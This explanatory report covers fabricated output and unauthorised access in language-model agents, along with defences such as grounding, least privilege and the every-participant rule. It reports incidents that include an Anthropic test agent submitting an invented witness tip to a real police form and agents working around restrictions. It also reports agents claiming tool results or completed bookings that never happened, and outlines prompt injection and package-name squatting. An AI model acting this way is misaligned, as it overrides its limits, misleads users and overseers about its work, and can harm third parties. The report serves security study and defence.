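# Wrong actions and unauthorised access in language-model systems: what grounding in structured data and access permissions can prevent

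## What are the two risks, and what does each need to cause harm?

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to predict what text is likely to come next. It answers a question by predicting the reply one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. On its own, a model can only return text to whoever asked. Many organisations now connect one to their own records and software, so that staff or customers can ask about an order or a contract in ordinary language and, in some systems, have the program act on it.

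The connection is made through tool calls, which are structured requests from the model to run a function with named parameters, such as looking up order 5512 or refunding €80 on it. The model writes only the text of the request. Ordinary software runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. An agent is a language model that works in steps and can call tools that read or change things outside the conversation. A refund agent might look up the order, read the refund policy, conclude that the shop owes the customer money and pay it, with no person involved at any step.

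This is a security matter because the harm a bad output can cause depends on what the model can access. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that the same text may be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on agents. They advised organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

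### Unauthorised access

Unauthorised access means that information reaches a person or program that has no permission to see it, which computer security classes as a failure of confidentiality. The information is usually accurate, and the harm tends to depend on that. Suppose an employee asks an assistant about pay in her department, and the assistant summarises a salary file that she could not have opened herself. The harm happens because the assistant can reach the file and no step between the file and the employee checks whether she is allowed to read it, even if nobody attacks the system and the model makes nothing up.

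Designers can easily create this situation. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks common security weaknesses in software, describes a tool that is meant to read the current user's documents but logs in to the document store through a privileged account with access to every user's files. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* classes this as excessive permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a calendar bot that can see all meeting data when it needs only the requesting user's.

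An attacker can also exploit the gap. Someone with few privileges can get a program with more privileges to do what they could not do directly, which security engineers call a "confused deputy" problem. With language models, the usual method is prompt injection, in which an outsider places text where a model will read it to make the model follow their instructions, such as in an email or a web page that the agent opens while working.

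### Wrong action on fabricated output

Fabricated output, commonly called hallucination, is content that a language model presents as fact without support from its sources or the real world. The six agencies attribute it to training, which typically rewards output that resembles material people rate highly and does not teach the model to detect when it lacks the information to answer. The model then produces a plausible answer instead.

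The second risk is a wrong action on fabricated output, which happens when a person, a program or the model itself treats a fabrication as true and acts on it. A fabrication that nobody uses does little damage. Acting on one is a failure of integrity, the security objective that concerns whether data and operations are correct. Natanzi and Tang include the correctness of tool arguments in integrity, so a refund agent that invents an order number and then pays out on it has failed in this way.

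A model's errors can cause harm without an attacker. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* describes a scenario in which a company offers a chatbot for medical diagnosis without making sure it is accurate enough. Patients are harmed and the company loses in court, though everyone involved used the system as intended. An ordinary user may also act on an error. In an example from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, someone asks a model whether a suspicious email is safe, is wrongly told that it is, and clicks the link. Sometimes the model acts on its own error before a person does. In a hypothetical example from the security company Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a coding assistant hallucinates a vulnerability and files a critical ticket, and an engineer then spends three hours looking for a fault that does not exist.

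A wrong action can lead to unauthorised access. Coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, and OWASP describes attackers who collect the frequently suggested names and publish malicious packages under them. A developer who installs one has acted on a fabrication, which may give the attacker access to data. But either risk can also occur alone. An assistant can reveal salaries to a user who is not allowed to see them without fabricating anything, or invent an order number while reading only data its user may read.

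### Access permissions and grounding

An access permission is a rule that says which user or program may read or change which data. Each person and program has an account so that the system can identify who is asking. Writing rules for every account separately soon becomes unmanageable, so administrators attach most permissions to roles. A role is a named set of permissions, such as "payroll clerk", that any number of accounts can hold. When a clerk moves to another department, the administrator removes the role from the clerk's account, which also removes the permissions it gave.

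A permission can cover a whole database or a single table. Row-level security is finer and lets a user see only certain rows of a table. Suppose a sales table has a column for region. If the northern and southern managers both ask for total sales, the database adds up northern rows for one and southern rows for the other. The filter applies to whatever query the model writes, provided that the database receives the identity of the manager who is asking. If the assistant logs in through one shared account with access to every row, the database cannot distinguish between the managers.

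Row-level security is an enforced rule, meaning that ordinary code applies it outside the model. A developer could instead write into the model's instructions that each manager may see only their own region, but that is a request, which the model may fail to follow.

What an agent may read limits what it can disclose, while what it may change limits the damage a mistaken tool call can do directly. The joint guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners cites an email assistant with write access to any inbox as an example of overly broad permission. It recommends least privilege, which means giving each agent only the permissions its approved tasks require. In *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is…*, Constantin (2026) summarises similar recommendations from Steve Wilson, who co-led OWASP's work on language models: read-only tools, requests made under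 the user's own limited identity, software that enforces policy between the model and other systems, and human approval for anything hard to reverse.

However, read-only access does not remove the second risk. A clerk can read a fabricated account number and use their own permissions to send money to it, and no limit on the assistant's permissions would stop the payment.

Grounding means making a model's answer depend on data fetched for the question and not only on what the model learned in training. In the common method, retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input alongside the question. The data may also be structured, meaning that it is stored in a defined form such as database tables or knowledge graphs, which record facts as entities joined by named relationships. A query can then fetch an exact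 figure, so the model need not recall or estimate it. Grounding is meant to reduce fabrication, but it does not guarantee that the data will support the answer. The six agencies warn that a grounded agent may still draw on its internal knowledge, often without making this clear.

### A simple accounting for the second risk

Security assessments commonly combine the likelihood of an event with its impact. The US standards body NIST splits the likelihood in two. In an example from the FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30*, the overall likelihood that a website goes down depends on the chance of an attack and on the chance that an attack, once it happens, causes downtime. The same split suits fabricated output:

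**expected harm = chance of fabrication × chance that someone or something acts on it × size of the harm the action can do**

The second factor is the chance of action given that a fabrication has occurred, and the third is the average harm given that the action has followed. In symbols, with F for fabrication, A for the action and H for the harm that results,

$$E[H] = P(F) \times P(A \mid F) \times E[H \mid F, A]$$

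In an example with invented numbers, a refund agent handles 1,000 requests and fabricates something that matters, such as a purchase that never took place, in 20 of them (2%). Half of those fabrications lead to a refund, which makes 10 wrong actions. If a wrong refund costs €300 on average, the expected loss is €3,000, or €3 per request.

Each remedy mainly lowers a different factor. Grounding lowers the first, and checking lowers the second, whether a person reviews the refund or a program compares it with the order records. Permissions mainly lower the third, for instance by capping the amount the agent can pay. The figures below are again invented, and each row includes only the change listed in it.

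| Change to the system | Fabrications | Wrong actions | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 | €3,000 |
| Grounding cuts fabrication from 2% to 0.5% | 5 | 2.5 | €750 |
| Checks cut the share that leads to action from 50% to 10% | 20 | 2 | €600 |
| A permission caps each refund at €50 | 20 | 10 | €500 at most |
| All three | 5 | 0.5 | €25 at most |

The cap limits the size of the agent's wrong refunds but does not reduce their number. A stricter permission can also reduce the second factor. An agent with no refund tool cannot pay anyone, although a staff member who believes its answer still can.

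The last row is the least reliable because it multiplies the three improvements together as if none affected the other factors, when in fact they do. People tend to check a system less when they find it reliable. If grounding reduces fabrication to 0.5%, as in the table, but staff check less and let 90% of fabrications through, the result is 4.5 wrong refunds and a loss of €1,350. That is still less than €3,000, but nearly twice the loss shown in the table. The fabrications that remain after grounding may also be more plausible, so reviewers are less likely to catch them. The dependence can also reduce losses. If staff check large refunds more carefully, the mistakes they miss will be small.

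The first factor depends on how many steps a request takes. If an agent has a 2% chance of fabricating at each of ten independent steps, the chance that it fabricates at least once is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The joint guidance describes how this can get worse when agents work together, because one agent may accept another's hallucinated output as true and build on it.

This arithmetic does not cover unauthorised access. Even if the assistant never fabricated anything, the salary file would be just as exposed. Grounding can increase that risk, because an assistant that fetches company data for every question needs permission to read it.

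### Where the two risks fall in the OWASP list

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications lists the ten most serious security risks for applications that use language models, and developers and security teams widely use it as a shared vocabulary. The current 2026 edition came out in August of that year, but many articles still cite the 2025 edition, which numbers the entries differently. Three entries matter most here.

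Sensitive information disclosure, ranked second in both editions, is the closest match for unauthorised access. It occurs when a system exposes confidential, regulated, privileged or proprietary data through an unauthorised channel (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*).

Two OWASP entries cover wrong action on fabricated output. Misinformation, which rose from ninth place to seventh, covers false or unsupported information that looks credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. This entry corresponds to the first two factors of the accounting. Excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third, covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output. OWASP attributes it to giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, so it relates to the third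 factor and partly to the second. OWASP's 2025 text on excessive agency lists hallucination first among the common triggers, ahead of prompt injection.

Some of the list's categories do not match the two risks exactly. The document tool with the privileged account appears under excessive agency, but the harm it causes is a breach of confidentiality. Prompt injection, ranked first, is a method of attack that can lead to either risk.

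The ranks do not measure how often each failure happens. Three-quarters of the weight comes from a vote among practitioners and one-quarter from recorded incidents, which OWASP used for the first time in this edition. According to Invicti, OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them. Such databases contain only what people noticed and reported, and they do not record how many requests went through without trouble, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate. They also undercount risks that organisations defend against well, which OWASP gives as the reason prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone.

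The practitioners' vote and the incident record agreed on sensitive information disclosure. They differed most on misinformation, which practitioners ranked near the bottom but which was near the top in the incident record. OWASP's explanation is that voters underestimated how often "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action" once people or software rely on a model's output.

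## How does fabricated output lead to a wrong action, and how often?

Language models learn spelling and grammar well from predicting text because both follow rules, but they are poor at learning facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthday of a little-known person. If the date appeared at most once in the training text, the model has little to infer it from. It can still predict that a date should come next, so it tends to produce one.

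*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower bound on a model's error rate for facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from that training can be expected to give a wrong date for at least about 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to admit that it does not know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while declining to answer earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for declining to answer.

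Their proposed remedy is to announce a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right then expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and the 20% guess has an expected score of −2.2.

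OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, because it almost never abstained. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on about half. A ranking by correct answers alone would put o4-mini ahead, even though it fabricated answers almost three times as often.

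### A person relies on it

The best-known examples come from the courts. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief that cited six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real and got the answer that it was. This check added almost no protection because it used the same system that had produced the error. A search in a legal database would have shown in minutes that the decisions did not exist. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Similar filings have continued, and the legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of them, which held several hundred by late 2025.

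A customer has less opportunity than a lawyer to check a chatbot's answer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused the refund. It argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told customers, and that the correct policy was on another page of the site. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia found no reason why a customer should trust one page of the website more than another, and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

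The Air Canada ruling is mainly useful as evidence of who pays when a customer relies on a wrong answer. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT made such models widely available.

### A program relies on it

Most software includes packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published in public registries. A developer installs a package by giving its name to a package manager, which downloads whatever the registry holds under that name. The downloaded code may run during installation. If a language model has made up the name, the installation normally fails and does little harm. But anyone can register an unused name, which makes the attack that OWASP describes possible.

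In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) measured how often models recommend software packages that do not exist. They used 16 models to generate 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code, then checked the recommended packages against the registries. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download and run. The models produced more than 205,000 different fabricated names.

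An attacker needs to know which package names to register, and models often invent the same name repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 requests that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same invented name came back every time for 43% of the requests and never came back for 39%. An attacker can therefore find useful names by asking a model ordinary programming questions and recording the answers.

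Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, tested whether anyone would install a package whose name language models had made up. He registered an empty package under the name "huggingface-cli", which models had kept recommending, and it drew more than 30,000 downloads in about three months in early 2024. The e-commerce company Alibaba had copied the installation command into the public instructions for one of its projects, so developers who followed them relied on the fabricated name without using a language model themselves.

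### An agent acts on its own invention

An agent can act on its own text before anyone has read it. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented statement to the Philadelphia Police Department during an automated test run by Anthropic, its developer. The model had to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the department collects information about unsolved killings.

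At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July the model filled in and submitted the tip form. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), it wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description", named the street mentioned on the page and asked the police to get in touch. Anthropic noted that the page contained no description of a suspect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model left the name and contact fields empty.

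The tip did little damage. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police department found it marked as spam in the website's records and that it never reached the centre that vets tips. Officials did not explain why it was marked as spam, so it is unclear whether the filter would stop a similar tip that included a name and a telephone number. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, ten weeks after the model sent it, and, by the department's account, told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

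Anthropic's own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), sorts a series of incidents into four categories, one of which is the submission of sensitive forms on real websites. The company had told the model not to log in to sites, open accounts, make purchases, make destructive submissions or enter personal data, but it had not ruled out submitting forms.

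The gap in the instructions meant that no rule stopped the model, but it does not explain why the model invented a witness. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task" and was not trying to mislead anyone. Anthropic added that its view might change with further analysis. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company describes most of the behaviours in its report as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. That does not seem to describe the tip, since nothing was blocking the model.

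If the example-content explanation is right, the case is unusual because the model used a real police form as though it were a place for practice text, rather than treating its own claim as true. Either way, a detective who read the tip could have gone looking for a suspect.

Anthropic shut down the test process, added a validation step for later tests and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also disclosed a separate case in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. In several of the other incidents, agents got around restrictions without fabricating anything.

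### How often agents act on things that are not there

One incident cannot provide a rate. For that, researchers need to put many agents into comparable situations and count. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, did this with 13 models. They define a hallucinated action as one that is unfaithful to the information the agent has in front of it, and they distinguish three kinds:

- The action is unfaithful to the task instructions. The agent uses functions that do not exist, for example, or pursues a wish that the user never expressed.
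- The action is unfaithful to the interaction history. The agent repeats a step it has already completed or ignores the result of an earlier one.
- The action is unfaithful to the environment, meaning the website or program in which the agent is working. It clicks a button that is not on the page, or carries on as if it had reached a page it never opened.

The Philadelphia tip would probably belong to the last kind, because it referred to a description that the page did not contain.

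Hallucinated actions are one kind of wrong action, but many others are ordinary mistakes. An agent that clicks a non-existent button has acted on something it made up, whereas one that opens the wrong menu because it does not know the software has made an ordinary mistake. Better knowledge of the software could prevent the ordinary mistake. In the hallucinated cases that Zhang and colleagues collected, however, the agent already had the information it needed and acted against it, so fetching more data would not obviously have helped.

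Such moments are hard to study because agents behave differently from run to run. An agent may fabricate at step 14 of one run and never reach that step in the next. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran agents in six existing test environments, including a simulated company, an online help desk and a set of software repositories. They searched the records by hand for points where an agent was likely to fabricate even though the correct decision was clear from the information available. At each point they saved everything the agent had received, including the task, the previous steps and the current screen, so that they could give any model the same snapshot and ask for the next action. To get more cases, they had OpenAI's o4-mini write variations on the snapshots, for example by changing an unexpected question from a colleague.

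In one snapshot, an agent asks a colleague, Huang Jie, for the list of participants in a meeting, and Huang Jie asks which department organised it. The agent has no information that answers this. DeepSeek's chat model invented an answer, the Engineering department, and asked for the list again. GPT-4o also invented an answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped and asked the person who had assigned the task, as a careful assistant would.

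A judge model, again o4-mini, scored each response as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated. The hallucination rate is the percentage of snapshots in which the response was clearly hallucinated. The table gives this rate for some of the models.

| Model | All situations | Question the agent cannot answer | Screen did not change as expected | Impossible goal | Pop-up on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
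| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29.0 | 37.1 | 20.5 | 45.7 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.8 | 32.8 | 26.9 | 41.2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.4 | 40.7 | 46.2 | 41.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 33.9 | 32.3 | 38.5 | 59.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.3 | 49.6 | 56.4 | 65.0 | 1.0 |

Pop-ups caused the fewest errors and impossible goals caused the most. When a user asked the agent to fill in a field that the form did not have, the models often acted as if the field existed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models invent things because training on open-ended conversation rewards a plausible continuation even when the model should report a problem.

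The snapshots contain only moments that the researchers selected because agents tend to fabricate there. Such moments are much rarer in ordinary work, so these rates do not mean that an agent using GPT-4o would go wrong in a third of its tasks. The judge, o4-mini, also makes mistakes. It agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample of 160 responses, so a gap of a few points between two models may mean little.

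The study shows that when an agent works alone, the fabrication and the action occur in the same step. In the three-factor accounting, the chance that the agent acts on a fabrication is then close to 100% unless something outside the model checks the step before it takes effect.

### The password sent to the wrong colleague

One of the snapshots comes from the simulated company, where an agent has to message several colleagues about passwords that had been invalid. It writes to Mike Chen first. Next it should open a chat with Mark Johnson, which takes one command to click a button and then another to enter Mark's username.

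The agent puts the username inside the click command. This is an ordinary wrong action, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to limited knowledge of how web pages work. The chat window does not change, and the agent receives a new description of the screen showing that it is still in the conversation with Mike. It proceeds as though the switch had worked and sends Mike the message meant for Mark, which contains Mark's password.

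The error involved both risks, because the agent acted on a situation it had fabricated and so sent confidential information to someone with no right to it. No attacker was involved, and the agent used only the access its task required, since it had to know both passwords and be able to write to both men. Ordinary software could have caught the mistake by comparing the name on the open chat with the intended recipient before the agent sent the message.

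### Invented values and results

Agents also fabricate when working with tools. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, examined 33,583 recorded runs of 13 models using simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. A program recomputed what the tools should have returned and compared this with each agent's calls and answer.

Some agents made up parameter names. The instructions named each tool but did not list its parameters, so an agent might send "duration" instead of the calendar's "duration_minutes". The tool rejected such calls, so they could do no harm. But a tool cannot reject a wrong value in the right format, such as another patient's number.

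To find out what happens after such a value gets through, Gurram changed one value in an agent's first call before the tool ran it, then let the agent continue with the result. For example, a request for the weather in London might become a request for Manchester. Seven models completed 1,085 pairs of runs, each pair with one run changed and one unchanged. The share of wrong final answers was 52% without the change and 75% with it. Among the runs in which every call was valid, the share rose from 26% to 71%.

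The change turned 286 correct answers into wrong ones. In 157 of these, the agent never repeated the call with the right value, although its original request had nearly always been right. These results suggest that the models tested seldom noticed a wrong value afterwards, but they do not show how often models invent one, because the experimenter introduced the error.

An agent can also report a result without running the tool, or claim to have made a booking that never went through. Gurram counts both as fabrication. The next table shows how often they occurred in runs without altered values. The results for o3-mini come from only 35 runs, and those for the other models from 306 each.

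| Model | Correct (%) | Fabricated result or completion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 77.1 | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.3 | 12.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 56.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 47.1 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7 | 12.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.6 | 51.0 |

The runs with an altered value covered all 13 models. In these runs, the share of answers that reported a tool result without any tool output ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model. These figures are lower bounds, because the rule used to identify such answers missed roughly a third of the cases that a judge model flagged.

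The harness, the software that passes text between the model and the tools, caused many of the fabrications. The models often wrote a tool request and a final answer together. The harness accepted the answer and ended the run before executing the request, so the answer contained a made-up result. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model ran no tool. One open model, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% when it could use its built-in format for tool calls. Developers can therefore prevent many of these fabrications without changing the model, by making the harness wait for the tool's result before accepting an answer.

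The simulated tools do not appear to cause the fabrication. When four OpenAI models did the same 80 tasks with simulated tools and then with real ones, the fabrication rates were 13.8% and 11.6% respectively, a difference that chance could easily explain.

People did not reliably notice these fabrications. Three annotators judged a sample of the runs by comparing each answer with only a description of the task. In eight runs, the agent had called no tool but described a plausible result, and most of the annotators marked the answer correct. A simple text-matching score overstated success even more, rating Gemini 2.0 Flash correct in 63% of runs, against 5.6% when Gurram checked what the model had done. A reviewer who sees only the agent's final message has much the same information as the annotators had.

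An automatic check did not do much better. Gurram tested a program that withheld an answer after repeated tool errors, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld a third of the answers, and the share of tasks that ended in a wrong answer fell from 56% to 33%. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have reduced it to 37%. Under the stricter scoring, the program caught fewer wrong answers than random withholding would have. The number rule made mistakes partly because it also counted list numbering and parts of dates.

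### Checking what changed instead of what the agent reports

Evaluators can catch false claims of completion by checking the records. In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) built copies of four workplace services (Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar) and gave nine models 224 tasks in them. Their software compared the database before and after each task. The agent passed only if it had made every required change and no others, apart from details such as timestamps.

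In one task, the agent has to delete the misfiled copy of a file about Argentina's economic crisis, read the other copy and tag it if it mentions Argentina. An agent that deletes the wrong copy fails, even if it reports success. About two-thirds of the tasks leave out identifiers that the agent needs, such as a file or channel number, so it has to look them up. An invented identifier would normally lead to an error or a change in the wrong place.

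DeepSeek-V3.2 passed the most tasks, at 76%, and Llama 4 Scout the fewest, at 29%. Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that later sent the Philadelphia tip, passed 50%. The failure rates are only an upper limit on how often fabrication did damage, which for DeepSeek-V3.2 is 24% of tasks. An agent may also fail because it misunderstands the request, plans badly or gives up halfway, and an agent that gives up may have changed nothing.

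### How far the older rates still hold

None of these experiments includes a model released in the second half of 2026. The models in Zhang and colleagues' study and in Gurram's date from 2025 or earlier, and the package experiment is older. Developers have since replaced nearly all of these models, so the percentages don't reliably predict how a current agent will behave.

The snapshot results include several pairs of older and newer models from the same developer, which give some idea of how fast the rates were changing. The overall hallucination rate fell from 36.9% to 30.8% between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 30.8% to 29.0% between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 44.2% to 43.3% between Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3. These improvements are small, and Claude's rate on pop-ups rose from 8% to 15%. Progress since then may well have been faster. Wrong answers fell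 much more between o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini, although that test covered factual questions, not actions.

The findings that depend on the surrounding software are probably less out of date than the rates. A harness that accepts an answer before the tool has run will pass on invented results from any model that produces them, and a package manager will still install whatever an attacker has registered. An organisation that wants a current rate can test its own agent using Pysklo and colleagues' method, which compares records before and after a set of test tasks.

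## How does a language-model system give information to someone not entitled to it?

Whether an assistant leaks information depends largely on how text reaches the model. Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 72 papers on privacy in retrieval-augmented generation. In this technique, software first splits documents into short passages and stores each with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When someone asks a question, the software converts it to numbers in the same way and gives the model the passages whose numbers are closest.

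This search does not check who is asking unless a developer adds that check. Once a restricted passage is in the input, the model may repeat any part of it.

### The search account can read more than the user

Indexing software reads documents through an account, and developers often choose one that can open everything because the index has to serve the whole company. If the software copies the text into the index without the list of people allowed to read each file, the search cannot filter its results by permission. A trainee who asks about redundancy plans gets the same passages as the finance director. The trainee still cannot open the original file, and its access log shows nothing unusual because the passages came from the index.

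In June 2025 the work-management company Asana found a related fault in the connector that lets AI applications read its customers' projects. The connector served many organisations, and a bug could have let users in one see another's data. Asana took it offline for nearly two weeks and notified about 1,000 customers. The company published little technical detail, and the fault may have been in the connector's checks rather than in the account it used.

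A person can also learn information they aren't entitled to without seeing any restricted text. One risk Bodea and colleagues list is membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record is in the store. For example, an assistant that declines to discuss "the disciplinary file on Karen Jones" confirms that the file exists.

### The user's own permissions are too wide

An assistant can follow every permission and still reveal a file that its owner thought was private. Suppose someone shares a salary spreadsheet with the whole company to save time and then forgets about it. Nobody opens the file for years because nobody knows where it is. An assistant that searches by meaning may find it the first time an employee asks what their manager earns.

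Customers of Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files, found that it could let employees read human-resources documents and the chief executive's emails, according to a November 2024 press report cited in *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025). Copilot searches with the user's permissions, so the main cause was that customers had set those permissions too loosely, sometimes years earlier.

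The recorded permissions allowed these employees to see the files, although the organisation would not have wanted them to. Such leaks are hard to detect because no log marks them as violations. Someone who knows what each file is for has to notice that too many people can open it.

### A model trained on restricted documents

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller, specialised collection of text. A company might fine-tune a model on its own contracts to draft new ones in the house style. The model then retains some of the contracts' contents, but has no list of who is allowed to see each fact.

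Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft give the hypothetical example of a company that trains a model on documents including its pay policies, then lets everyone use it. Bob, who doesn't work in human resources, can't open the policies but can ask the model about them. The model may paraphrase them, so a search for copied sentences would not catch every leak. Bob might also receive confidential information without seeking it, such as a salary range when he asks for help with a job advertisement.

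Language models can repeat their training text word for word. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues examined 1,800 passages generated by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that 604 contained memorised text. Some included real people's names and contact details. The researchers had picked the passages most likely to be memorised, so the proportion, about a third, is far above the rate in ordinary use. GPT-2 was trained on public web pages, not company files, but fine-tuning a model on such files uses the same learning process. Bhatt and colleagues cite later studies in which memorisation increased with the size of the model and of its training data.

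They find three kinds of defence insufficient. One is to remove names and other personal details before training, but a confidential strategy may contain no such details. Another is to scan answers for sensitive patterns such as card numbers, but a scanner cannot determine whether a sentence about pay came from a document the user may not read. The same sentence may be fine to show a colleague in human resources.

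The third defence, differential privacy, adds randomness during training so that no single record has much influence on the result. A parameter ε (epsilon) sets how much influence remains. For two collections *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, a training method *M* must satisfy

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S]$$

for every set *S* of possible results. If ε is 0.1, including or leaving out one document can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.11. But company secrets often run through many documents. For 50 documents about the same planned merger, the guarantee weakens to a factor of *e*⁵, or about 148. A company could restore the original protection by using a much smaller ε, but Bhatt and colleagues argue that the added randomness would make the model useless for practical work.

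### A conversation with several participants

An email reply involves at least two people, but permissions usually concern only one at a time. Suppose Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply to Bob, a supplier who wants to confirm a delivery date. The assistant searches her mailbox with her permissions and finds a note about her company's plan to replace Bob in the autumn. The note is relevant, so the assistant may mention it. Alice might notice this in the draft, but some assistants send replies without showing them to anyone.

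An assistant can also leak information through a shared document. If Alice asks it to improve a paragraph and it adds information from files that only she can read, Bob will see that information when he opens the document the next day. The agent that sent a password to the wrong colleague caused a similar leak because it was mistaken about who was in the conversation.

Bhatt and colleagues point out that the wording of a request does not determine whether the assistant should answer it. An employee's manager and an outsider could ask for a project's revenue in the same words. The decision depends on who will receive the answer, which a filter that examines only the text cannot identify.

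### The every-participant rule

Their solution is to use a document only if everyone involved is entitled to read it. For fine-tuning, this means treating access to the model as access to every document in its training collection. If *A*(*d*) is the set of people allowed to read document *d*, and *T* is the training collection, then the people who may use the model are those who appear in every list:

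$$U(T) = \bigcap_{d \in T} A(d)$$

For retrieval, software checks each document before adding it to the model's input. If *P* is the set of participants, document *d* may go in only when

$$P \subseteq A(d)$$

When Bob writes to Alice and copies in Charlie, all three must have permission to see the information the assistant uses. In a shared document, the participants include everyone who can read it. If the assistant uses a fine-tuned model, that model must also have been trained only on documents that all the participants can access. Where no such model exists, as when Bob works for another company, the assistant must use a general public model instead.

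The argument for the rule is that a model cannot reveal a document it has never received. Bhatt and colleagues call the protection provable, in contrast to filters that catch only some leaks. But the proof assumes that the access lists are right. Every participant would pass the check for the forgotten salary spreadsheet, for example. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that companies must find and correct such errors separately.

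### What the rule costs in usefulness

A company that fine-tunes a model has to choose between one that many people can use and one that has learned from many documents. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff and 6,000 documents. Everyone can read 2,000 of the documents, only the 300 engineers can read another 3,000, and only the 50 people in human resources can read the last 1,000. Nobody belongs to both departments.

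| Model for | People who may use it | Documents it may learn from | People × documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Engineers | 300 | 5,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Human resources | 50 | 3,000 | 150,000 |
| Nobody (all documents used) | 0 | 6,000 | 0 |

Bhatt and colleagues propose choosing the combination with the largest product when the number of people is multiplied by the number of documents. Finding it is simple here, but the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Their software therefore uses a shortcut. For each distinct access list, it collects every document that all the people on the list can read, then adds anyone else who can read all of those documents. It keeps the resulting combination with the largest product. The method suits companies in which a few groups control access to most files. Microsoft has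 built a version into Copilot Tuning, its product for fine-tuning models on a customer's data.

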